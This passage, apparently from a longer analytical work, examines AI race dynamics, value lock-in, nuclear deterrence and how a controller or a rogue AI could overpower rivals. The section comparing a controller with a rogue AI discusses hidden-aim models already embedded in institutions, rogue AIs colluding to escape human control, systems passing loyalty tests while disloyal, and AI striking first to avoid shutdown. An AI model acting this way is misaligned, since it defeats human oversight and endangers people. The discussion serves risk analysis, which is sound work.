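A racer could also reply that a fast takeoff would let the leader be cautious without losing its lead. If capability doubled every week, a leader three months ahead could stop for a month to work on control and still be about 400 times as capable as the follower when it resumed. But the leader would have to know how far behind the follower was, and a month of human work would have to produce controls for an AI that might become 20 times as capable the following month.

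Katzke and Futerman doubt that the leader would have three months to spare. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose everything would have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the AI was finished. They see three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and the leader would have no one to beat. The leader might hide its project, but power stations, supply chains and researchers' movements are hard to hide. Or the rival might believe it could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, since a rival that can't steal the research has more reason to attack the facilities.

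Even a state that avoided war and kept control of its AI might not benefit from winning. The few people directing the AI would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think this concentration of power would probably destroy the liberal democracy that Americans were racing to protect.

They conclude from these dangers that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

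However, this result depends on the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose. They give a state only 2 for winning alone because they expect winning to be so dangerous. A state that was sure it could control its AI might value winning above 10, and would then race even against a rival that was certain to hold back. They also describe a United States that is 90% sure it could control superintelligence, but thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Since it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it builds, preferring a 10% risk to a 20% one.

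### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Both the promise and the trap depend on progress becoming very fast, and some measurements from 2026 suggest that it has begun to speed up. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models on its own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

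This pattern might reflect an early intelligence explosion or a backlog of research reaching models all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president had described a model from around March as two years of research producing results at once. The older figures fit that account, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of data.

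Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and named the omission of reinforcement learning as a limitation. The next day, a METR research note addressed why OpenAI's loss has broken its old trend while two broader indices of capability have not. METR tentatively suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

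The loss figures are therefore weak evidence of an explosion, but other evidence suggests rapid progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, based on the company's contributors merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. That would be a substantial gain, but it need not double the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power.

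Researchers are divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when one might come, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the philosopher David Thorstad among critics who think the case for one often rests on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth, or about what intelligence would achieve in practice. Ege Erdil, who has worked on mathematical models of the process, was still forecasting a longer wait in November 2026. These doubts are consistent with AI speeding up research, because a feedback loop can speed it up a good deal and still run into a bottleneck.

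The broader record of AI capabilities suggests a more modest explanation than an explosion. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up once, by about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so both may have come from training models to reason, which Anthropic began doing on a large scale later than OpenAI. If a twofold speed-up cuts the doubling time from 12 months to six, a three-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.41 instead of 1.19.

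OpenAI's speed-up put it ahead of everyone for a while. About a year later, Anthropic had its own speed-up and took the lead.

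## The singleton and the lock-in of values

OpenAI lost its lead within about a year. Rulers have usually kept power for longer, but all have eventually lost it or died. Some writers on AI argue that the winner of a race to superintelligence might neither lose power nor die, because the winner could stop everyone else from catching up, and AI could remove most of the usual causes of a regime's fall. The winner would then hold power for centuries, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts.

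### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which a single top decision-maker can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a dictator, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom allows that even a moral code could count, if everyone found it in their interest to follow it and to favour others who did. Life under a singleton might be as varied as life in a liberal democracy, and a machine singleton might do so little beyond guaranteeing security that people hardly noticed it.

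Bostrom discusses the singleton partly as a solution to coordination failures such as arms races, which any singleton could end. He also lists the danger that one state or small group gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else. A singleton that already existed might have shared the technology's benefits more equally.

He thinks that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but he warns that everything would then depend on it. A bad singleton would lack the outside pressures that can correct an ordinary state. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people may leave, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, and its reformers can learn from better-run countries.

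*The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), an article from the US Marine Corps University Press, uses the term quite differently, mainly to mean an AI that might one day make decisions for a whole military or society. Zweibelson thinks such an AI might free humanity from war, but also that adversaries might try to build their own first, in a competition that could dwarf the space and nuclear races. Bostrom, by contrast, recommended a good singleton partly as a way to avoid arms races.

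### How rule could become permanent

Lock-in is the fixing of one set of values or one ruler's power for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it more exactly: a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows. The definition includes cases where the rulers could change course at any time but never will.

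MacAskill illustrates the three researchers' argument with a hypothetical country that dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution in force forever. The country trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and builds military and police robots that obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AI in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As later versions learn and change, the country reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret what they wrote. A dictator could use the same method to enforce a list of personal instructions.

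Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and outlive them. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Simpler machines might be enough. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) points out that automated security and surveillance could reduce a regime's need for support from the public or the wider elite, which could let its members keep more of the country's wealth for themselves.

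Total surveillance might be necessary only at first. Most of the beings in such a world would probably be AIs, and MacAskill expects a dictator to design them to approve of the regime. If they were certain never to rebel, nobody would need to watch them. The regime would also have no foreign rival left to conquer it, and once civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could, no new invention would upset the balance of power.

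A ruler could start with only some of this. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their position for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each one after that. The ruler then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the ruler is bound to fall eventually, but still has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which together last 10,230 years.

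### What permanence does to the calculation

In the earlier calculation, an actor without rivals who stood to gain 1 or lose 5 needed to be about 83% confident of taking control for the attempt to be worthwhile. Suppose the gain of 1 stood for ten years of rule. If the winner could rule for a thousand years and valued each year equally, the gain would be 100. With the loss still at 5, an actor only 5% confident of success would find the attempt worthwhile.

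But the loss might not stay at 5. Medicine that kept a ruler alive for a thousand years could do the same for other people, so an actor who expected a long and comfortable life without racing would also lose that life if the AI escaped. If this raises the loss to 500, the actor again needs to be 83% confident. Permanence is therefore most tempting to people who think only the winner will live that long.

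It can also change the decision of someone who does not want to rule. Suppose a government would gain nothing by winning and is 80% confident that it could control the AI. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 50% chance that a rival will build the AI, with the same 80% chance of control. If the government builds first, the rival cannot build one. An escaped AI is a loss of 5 whoever built it, so building has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1.

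If the rival's dominance would last only a few years and be a loss of 1, the expected loss from holding back is 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.9, and the government holds back. If the rival's dominance would be permanent and be a loss of 4, the expected loss from holding back is 2.1, and the government builds.

Karnofsky (2021) similarly predicts in *How to make the best of the most important century?* that countries suspecting each other of planning a permanent regime might compete, or attack early, to prevent it. He generally ranks misaligned AI as worse than the outcomes of such a struggle, except when power goes to people who deliberately inflict suffering. MacAskill thinks that people likely to become world dictators are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths. Someone who believes this of a rival may consider permanent rule by that rival worse than losing control to an AI.

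A rival's good intentions wouldn't remove this fear. MacAskill observes that failing to lock in one's values can seem morally reckless. A democratic government that could entrench democracy forever would have to decide whether to risk a fascist takeover in some later century, and a fascist government would have the same worry about democracy. Each therefore has reason to expect that the other, if it won, would try to make its victory permanent.

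### Where permanence might fail

In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky calls his own treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to MacAskill's earlier book, he argues that immortality doesn't keep values fixed. Software is immortal but "consistently rots", and cities, firms and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change greatly.

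The earlier calculation about passing loyalty down through twenty generations of AI assumed that nobody could restore loyalty once it was lost. The stored original in MacAskill's example might make restoring it possible, but this is only a partial answer. The original would have to judge systems much more capable than itself, some of which might pass its tests without being loyal. It would also have to apply old instructions to situations nobody had imagined when it was trained. And because an exact copy preserves mistakes, every later check would confirm any slight misunderstanding the first AI had of its ruler.

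Succession remains a problem for as long as rulers age. A 70-year-old who won the race would need life extension to arrive within a decade or two, or would have to trust an heir. Handing power to digital copies might not solve the problem. If Stalin had filled the Politburo with copies of himself, every member would have had the personality of a man who killed around a million people in the Great Terror while purging the Communist Party and society of opposition. The copies would agree if all he wanted was for communism to prevail, but if each wanted to be in charge, their goals would conflict even though their characters were identical.

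A ruling group of different people would have more to disagree about. Politicians can often accept defeat because the next government may reverse the decision. Members of a cabinet or company board writing permanent rules could not expect a later reversal, and they would have to settle their disagreements before the AI had anything to enforce.

MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could later give up power or reconsider their values, but he thinks extensive reflection would be less likely, because a dictator would never have to hear an opposing view. Future technology might even let zealots make their own beliefs unshakeable.

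Because of this possibility, the ruler must decide whether the AI should follow their latest orders or their original instructions. If it follows the latest orders, the ruler can overturn everything the regime stood for by changing their mind. Enforcing the original instructions whatever the ruler now says may preserve the original values, but the ruler then no longer controls the AI and is subject to it like everyone else.

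Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but that is too far off to deter many rulers. Drift and succession are more serious objections because they could end a regime within decades. Still, the prospect of a long rule could tempt a listener who doesn't believe in an eternal one. In the calculation above, even a hundred years of rule would reduce the confidence an actor needed from 83% to about 33%, if the loss stayed at 5.

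### A prize too large to need winning alone

That calculation treats the thousandth year of power as worth as much as the first. Most people's wants are easier to satisfy than that implies. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. They make a similar point about wealth, where each additional million matters less to someone who already has a hundred million.

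Superintelligence might also make it very cheap to satisfy everyone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year and provide futuristic health care. For eight billion people, the income alone would require a world economy of $6.4 quadrillion, roughly 50 times the present one. Bostrom and colleagues cite Hanson's estimate that cheap human-level AI could plausibly increase output by several orders of magnitude within a few years.

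Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works out what a guaranteed share would be worth to the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1, and each is equally likely to come out ahead. With a deal, each gets 5,000. Both value resources by order of magnitude, so 1 unit is worth 0 to them, 10 units are worth 1, 100 are worth 2, and 10,000 are worth 4. The gamble therefore has an expected value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while the 5,000 units from a deal are worth about 3.7.

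The other half would add only 0.3, so each country prefers an even split unless it thinks its chance of winning is above about 92%. Even if one country is more confident than that, an uneven split can suit both. A country with a 99% chance would accept anything over about 9,120 units, and its rival would much prefer the remaining 880 to a 1% chance of winning.

Promises to share could weaken the motive to race even if the shares were unequal. If both countries credibly promised to leave the loser a tenth of everything, the difference between winning and losing would fall from 4 to about 0.95. Such a promise would also reassure the government that wanted only to avoid living under its rival forever.

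A promise to share is hard to make credible, because a country confident that it could take everything would have a strong motive to break its word and little reason to fear sanctions. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and monitor each other closely, so that no single violation would give either a decisive strategic advantage. Nuclear treaties such as SALT and START similarly relied on mutual verification. Forethought also argues for making the deal early, because the expected gain from sharing shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer.

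AI might enforce such a treaty even against the country that built the AI. MacAskill thinks two countries could make an agreement binding indefinitely, the same way a single dominant country would make its constitution binding, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey the agreement. So anyone who believes AI could make one ruler's power permanent has reason to believe it could make a fair division of power permanent too. Both would require AI that keeps following its instructions.

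### Wants that a share would not satisfy

Some goals have no limit. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many temples as possible, or as many happy people, gets twice as much from 10,000 units as from 5,000. At even odds, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to them, slightly more than the 5,000 from the deal. Forethought notes that impartial moral values may scale with resources in this way, so the exception covers some altruists as well as fanatics. They would still have a reason to share if they thought the race itself was dangerous. A 10% chance that racing would destroy everything lowers the value of the gamble to about 4,500 units.

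Status is harder to divide than wealth, because two people can't both be above everyone else. Two rulers with 5,000 units each would be richer than anyone in history, but each would still have an equal. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that typical individuals' appetite for power is soon satisfied. Heads of state and founders of AI companies are not typical, since many of them spent years competing for the top position.

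An actor may also hate what the rival would do with its half, which formal race models call enmity. Even then, opposed values rarely conflict over everything. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* considers people who want fewer wild animals to suffer and deep ecologists who want to preserve nature. If the ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species, the two groups could agree to have far fewer termites and cockroaches. Two governments might similarly divide the galaxy and ban torture in both halves. They would have much less to trade if one wanted power mainly to punish its enemies and the other found that punishment intolerable.

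## Unprepared humanity and rivals with AI of their own

Two governments have a reason to divide the galaxy only while neither is sure of defeating the other. The fourth premise of the controller inference is that everyone else is no harder to overpower than humanity is in the warning, which implies that one government could be sure. In the warning, humanity usually notices the conflict too late and has no comparable AI on its side, but a government that set out to dominate the world would face alert generals with AI perhaps a few months behind its own.

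### The same AI in two different fights

Suppose an AI could overpower an unprepared humanity. Some of its advantages would disappear if it worked for a government instead of itself.

The first is access. If copies of one company's model draft memos in a hundred ministries and guard the networks of a thousand firms, and the model has hidden aims, those copies are already inside and don't need to break in. The company's own government can't count on the same access to its enemies. China's general staff is unlikely to run its air defences on an American model, and if it did, it would check the model thoroughly for secret loyalties to Washington.

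A controller also has a harder time gaining trust than an AI does. Officers who have followed an AI's advice for years may follow it even when it leads to disaster, but they are suspicious of any proposal from a hostile government.

A rogue AI might also find partners among the AIs of other countries. If American and Chinese developers had both built systems with hidden aims, each system could gain by helping the other escape human control. An American AI that obeys a human has less to offer a Chinese AI. A loyal Chinese AI would report its approach, and a disloyal one might prefer a partner without a human master. Collusion between rogue AIs is still far from certain, because two AIs with different aims would also compete for whatever they took from people.

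Finally, a rogue AI may not care how many people die. Nuclear weapons deter governments by threatening their populations, but the AI has no population. Even while it still needed human workers, it might accept losing forty cities in order to win, which hardly any president would do.

The controller also has resources that a rogue AI must steal or do without. A state can order chips by the million, take over factories and test weapons openly. It has an army, allies and laws that its citizens mostly obey, and its nuclear weapons protect its data centres. Engineers who discover a rogue AI early enough can shut off its electricity and lose some revenue, but a foreign government that wants to stop a nuclear-armed state's AI has to risk a war.

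Many of these advantages help more at home than abroad. A president's legal authority ends at the border, and open preparations alert the people they threaten. If satellites photograph a new drone factory, for example, countries that might have stayed neutral can join the other side. They can't respond this way to a rogue AI that stays hidden.

Which of the two has the better chance therefore depends on the opponent:

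| Opponent | Better placed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People everywhere who trust the AI with their institutions | Rogue AI | It is already inside, and nobody is resisting |
| The controller's own country | Controller | Its orders can look lawful |
| A foreign state with no nuclear weapons or advanced AI | Controller | It has an army and little to fear from retaliation |
| People who discover the plan early | Controller | They can switch off a rogue AI more easily than a foreign state's AI |
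| An alert nuclear power with similar AI | Rogue AI, if the rival's AI would collude; otherwise probably neither | Retaliation would deter a controller |

The inference depends mostly on the contest with an alert nuclear power, since a controller who can't win that one can't overpower everyone else.

Discovering a rogue AI early can also make the contest with it dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence would come before it reached that level. People might then fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each could have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

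### How far behind the rivals are

An AI that could defeat people who have only the AI of 2026 might fail against people whose AI is almost as capable as it is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with numbered levels of capability. It suggests that dominating a competitor with level 15 AI might take level 30 AI, whereas advocates of racing seem to imagine a level at which AI would be decisive against anyone even one level lower. Humanity in a typical takeover story is near the bottom of such a scale, but a rival superpower would be near the top.

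Nobody outside the leading companies and governments can measure the gap between one state's best AI and another's. A rough substitute is the gap between the best models that anyone can download and the best that companies sell access to. Even a government with no AI developers of its own could run the downloadable models if it had the chips.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far behind each major downloadable model was by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, but the gap grows by a day each day that the leading downloadable model stays the same. Several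 other major releases since 2024 were between two and six months behind when they came out.

The gap nearly disappears on another index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported in October that the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53.

Hacking matters more in a conflict than general ability, and the gap between open and closed models is wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This was before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute had tested slightly older models and found them four to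 seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

A model that far behind can still do a good deal of damage. An October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A rival can inflict serious losses on a leader that attacks it, even if its AI is weaker than the leader's.

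None of these measurements includes models that companies keep to themselves. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition by August 2025, although the company would not release it for months. If a leader uses every new model privately for six months before selling access, a rival three months behind the leader's public models is nine months behind its private ones. But if the rival also keeps its models private for six months, the real gap is only three months. Unreleased models could hide a much larger lead, and outsiders can't tell whether they do.

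A company that hoped to dominate everyone would also have close rivals in its own country. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on Epoch's index of general capability, and that Google was closer to them than at any time since February.

### Copying and stealing a lead

A nine-month lead is useful only if the leader can keep it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could. Their first reason is that a spy could steal the model by copying its weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up. They put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 on a five-level scale of security, where the highest level would withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. They thought that reaching level four or five would take much more than quick fixes over a few months.

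A competitor that can't steal a model's weights can still use distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite the argument that each further advance from more data and computing power costs more than the last. If so, a leader has to spend heavily to get further ahead, while followers can approach the same point cheaply.

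These arguments are weaker against a state that treats AI as a military secret. It could prevent ordinary distillation by no longer selling access, and it could use AI to find weaknesses in its own security. A thief would also need enough chips to run the stolen model and enough skilled people to improve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better security might protect a lead, depending on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

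But secrecy also makes a model more valuable to steal. Acharya and Delaney call unreleased systems tempting targets for foreign adversaries, and a spy who obtains one could gain the advantage the leader was hiding.

If one state stole another's AI model, the original controller would lose its lead, which would make it less plausible that the controller could overpower everyone else. But the thief would also get any hidden aims that the developer had failed to notice. A disloyal AI would then have copies inside a rival's most secret institutions, which it might never have entered on its own, and the warning that AI could overpower humanity would become more plausible.

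Even a state that kept its lead in AI would have to turn it into military strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. The history of those technologies makes it rather unlikely that armies will quickly convert advances in AI into dominance.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A nuclear-armed country can lose every conventional battle and still be able to destroy its enemy's cities. To overpower such a country without losing cities this way, a controller would have to destroy the country's nuclear weapons before it could fire them, or intercept them in flight.

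Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find submarines and mass-produce interceptors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence might be undermined if a state merely believes an enemy could find its hidden weapons, since a government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to fire them early.

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks neither is likely. To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment have to work as planned. Nobody can rehearse the operation against the real target, so even a superb AI would have no test data for estimating the chance of success.

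Suppose the rival has 200 weapons, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two survive. To be 99% sure of destroying every weapon, the attacker would need to reduce the chance of missing each one to about 1 in 20,000.

The defender can also make the task harder, even without advanced AI. Fearon suggests decoys, bombers that stay in the air, and tables of random codes printed on paper. A colleague of his pointed out that if AI made the oceans transparent, the great powers could keep submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the enemy's navy. A general could choose between plans by tossing a coin in a private room, and no intelligence, however great, could predict the result, because it would lack the necessary information.

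Missile defence has a similar problem. The defender has to stop everything, while the attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if the defence were nearly perfect, a nuclear state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Fearon seems sceptical of the objection that AI would detect the smuggling too.

He calls this kind of debate "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because for each countermeasure someone can imagine a cleverer AI. He also notes that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

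Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People did not know about viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is a real danger. Speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

The calculation above treats each weapon as a separate target, but a superintelligence that got into the command system might disable them all at once. Fearon proposes disconnecting that system from outside networks much more rigorously. He has no answer if the AI can brainwash or blackmail the people who run it, though he considers mass mind control fanciful and doubts that nuclear weapons would be among our five worst problems if it were possible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more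 persuasive than human experts. Getting a missile crew to switch sides would be much harder than winning an argument, but Fearon's countermeasures help least against persuasion.

His argument is convincing about AI that gives an army better drones, sensors and plans, but less reassuring about an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond gorillas. However, the more capable an AI has to be to get past the countermeasures, the less reason its controller has to expect it to obey.

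If deterrence survives, even an enormous lead gives a controller little power over a nuclear state. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with America's, but the United States can't safely invade it, because Kim Jong Un would probably accept greater risks to keep power than Americans would to remove him. A controller with better AI might get better terms from such a state without being able to rule it.

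Countries without nuclear weapons would be less secure. Fearon thinks the first states to use AI well in battle might seize some territory from them, though he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. A controller could therefore be stronger than most countries but still unable to overpower everyone, because a few could remain unconquerable.

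Countermeasures take time to prepare, however, so a defender who learns of a breakthrough only when the attack begins is too late. Some countermeasures would also be dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities, or missiles that nobody can recall after launch, could turn a misunderstanding into a catastrophe.

Fearon says he has no considered view of AI that acts for itself, and his reasoning does not easily extend to it. Retaliation needs a target the enemy values. An AI with copies in a dozen countries has no capital city to threaten, and a state that bombed the data centres might kill many of the people it was trying to save. Someone could therefore agree with Fearon that nuclear weapons would stop a controller from conquering the world and still think a rogue AI could overpower humanity.

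### Why a believed prize invites attack

A rival acts on what it believes the leader's AI can do, and that belief may be quite wrong. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that the fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Fearon doubts that many leaders would calmly plan a preventive attack. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire.

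Suppose a government regards being dominated as a loss of 100 and a limited war as a loss of 30, and thinks that bombing the leader's data centres would halve the chance of domination. If it puts that chance at 20%, the attack reduces its expected loss by only 10, which is less than the loss from war. At 80%, the attack reduces it by 40, so the government has a reason to go to war. It has such a reason whenever its estimate is above 60%. A leader who boasts that its AI will rule the world raises its rival's estimate, and could push it above that threshold.

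Doubts about whether the leader can control its AI don't necessarily reassure the rival. In the earlier calculation, an AI wasn't worth building for an actor without rivals if the chance of controlling it was low enough. But the rival expects to be overpowered whether the leader's AI obeys or escapes. The rival is safer if the doubts persuade the leader to stop, but has even more to fear if the leader dismisses them and the rival believes them.

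In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed turning this fear into a system of deterrence, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, any state that tried to build superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the facilities. If every state expected this, none would try to build superintelligence.

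Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author had earlier criticised the proposal with two colleagues at the research organisation RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to start one. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could also prevent it, so the threat would give each side another reason to hurry.

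Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum further argue that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. A government that doesn't think its rivals fear superintelligence won't expect them to attack. Better security could also make sabotage and hacking useless, leaving missiles as the only threat. One side might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced AI was inside. MAIM couldn't last forever either, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers train powerful AI without huge data centres.

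They don't reject deterrence entirely, because it might buy time for safety research and because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war. They can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk.

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) give several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war. Policy-makers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

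But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might risk one again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Taiwan increases the danger, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China and the United States already risk a conflict over it.

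One way to reduce the danger is to make losing the AI race less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military abilities AI gives its adversaries. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack beforehand or to gamble on getting there first. They don't offer this as a way to win the race or slow it down.

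### A lead that outruns copying, spying and attack

A controller could still overpower its rivals if its lead grew quickly enough. Suppose two states start at the same level, a 15-level lead is decisive, and the follower obtains each of the leader's advances six months later, by research or theft. If the leader gains one level a month, its lead never exceeds six levels. If it gains three levels a month, its lead reaches 15 levels after five months and can grow to 18.

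With better spying, the follower might get each advance after two months. A leader that gains three levels a month would then stay at most six ahead, and it would need to gain more than seven and a half a month for a decisive lead. The follower could also attack before the leader had a decisive lead. At three levels a month, a leader that needs five months to get that lead is only 12 levels ahead if the follower notices and strikes at the end of the fourth.

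To be decisive against a nuclear rival, the gap would have to be large enough to overcome decoys, hidden submarines and every other countermeasure the rival could prepare in the meantime. A fast enough takeoff might produce such a gap, but it would also make the AI harder to control.

A leader in this position has a strong motive to hide how fast its AI is improving. Secrecy would give rivals less time to copy or bomb the AI, but it would also mean that fewer outsiders could check whether the AI was still obeying.

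## Belief in control in formal models of AI races

An actor with no rivals should build a powerful AI only if it is confident enough that it can control the AI. When there is a rival, the best choice also depends on what the rival does, and game theory is the standard way to analyse such decisions. Researchers have published several game-theoretic models of AI races since 2013. If everyone became less confident of control, the race would stop or slow down in some models and continue unchanged in others, depending mainly on what a player can do instead of racing.

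### A race that nobody can leave

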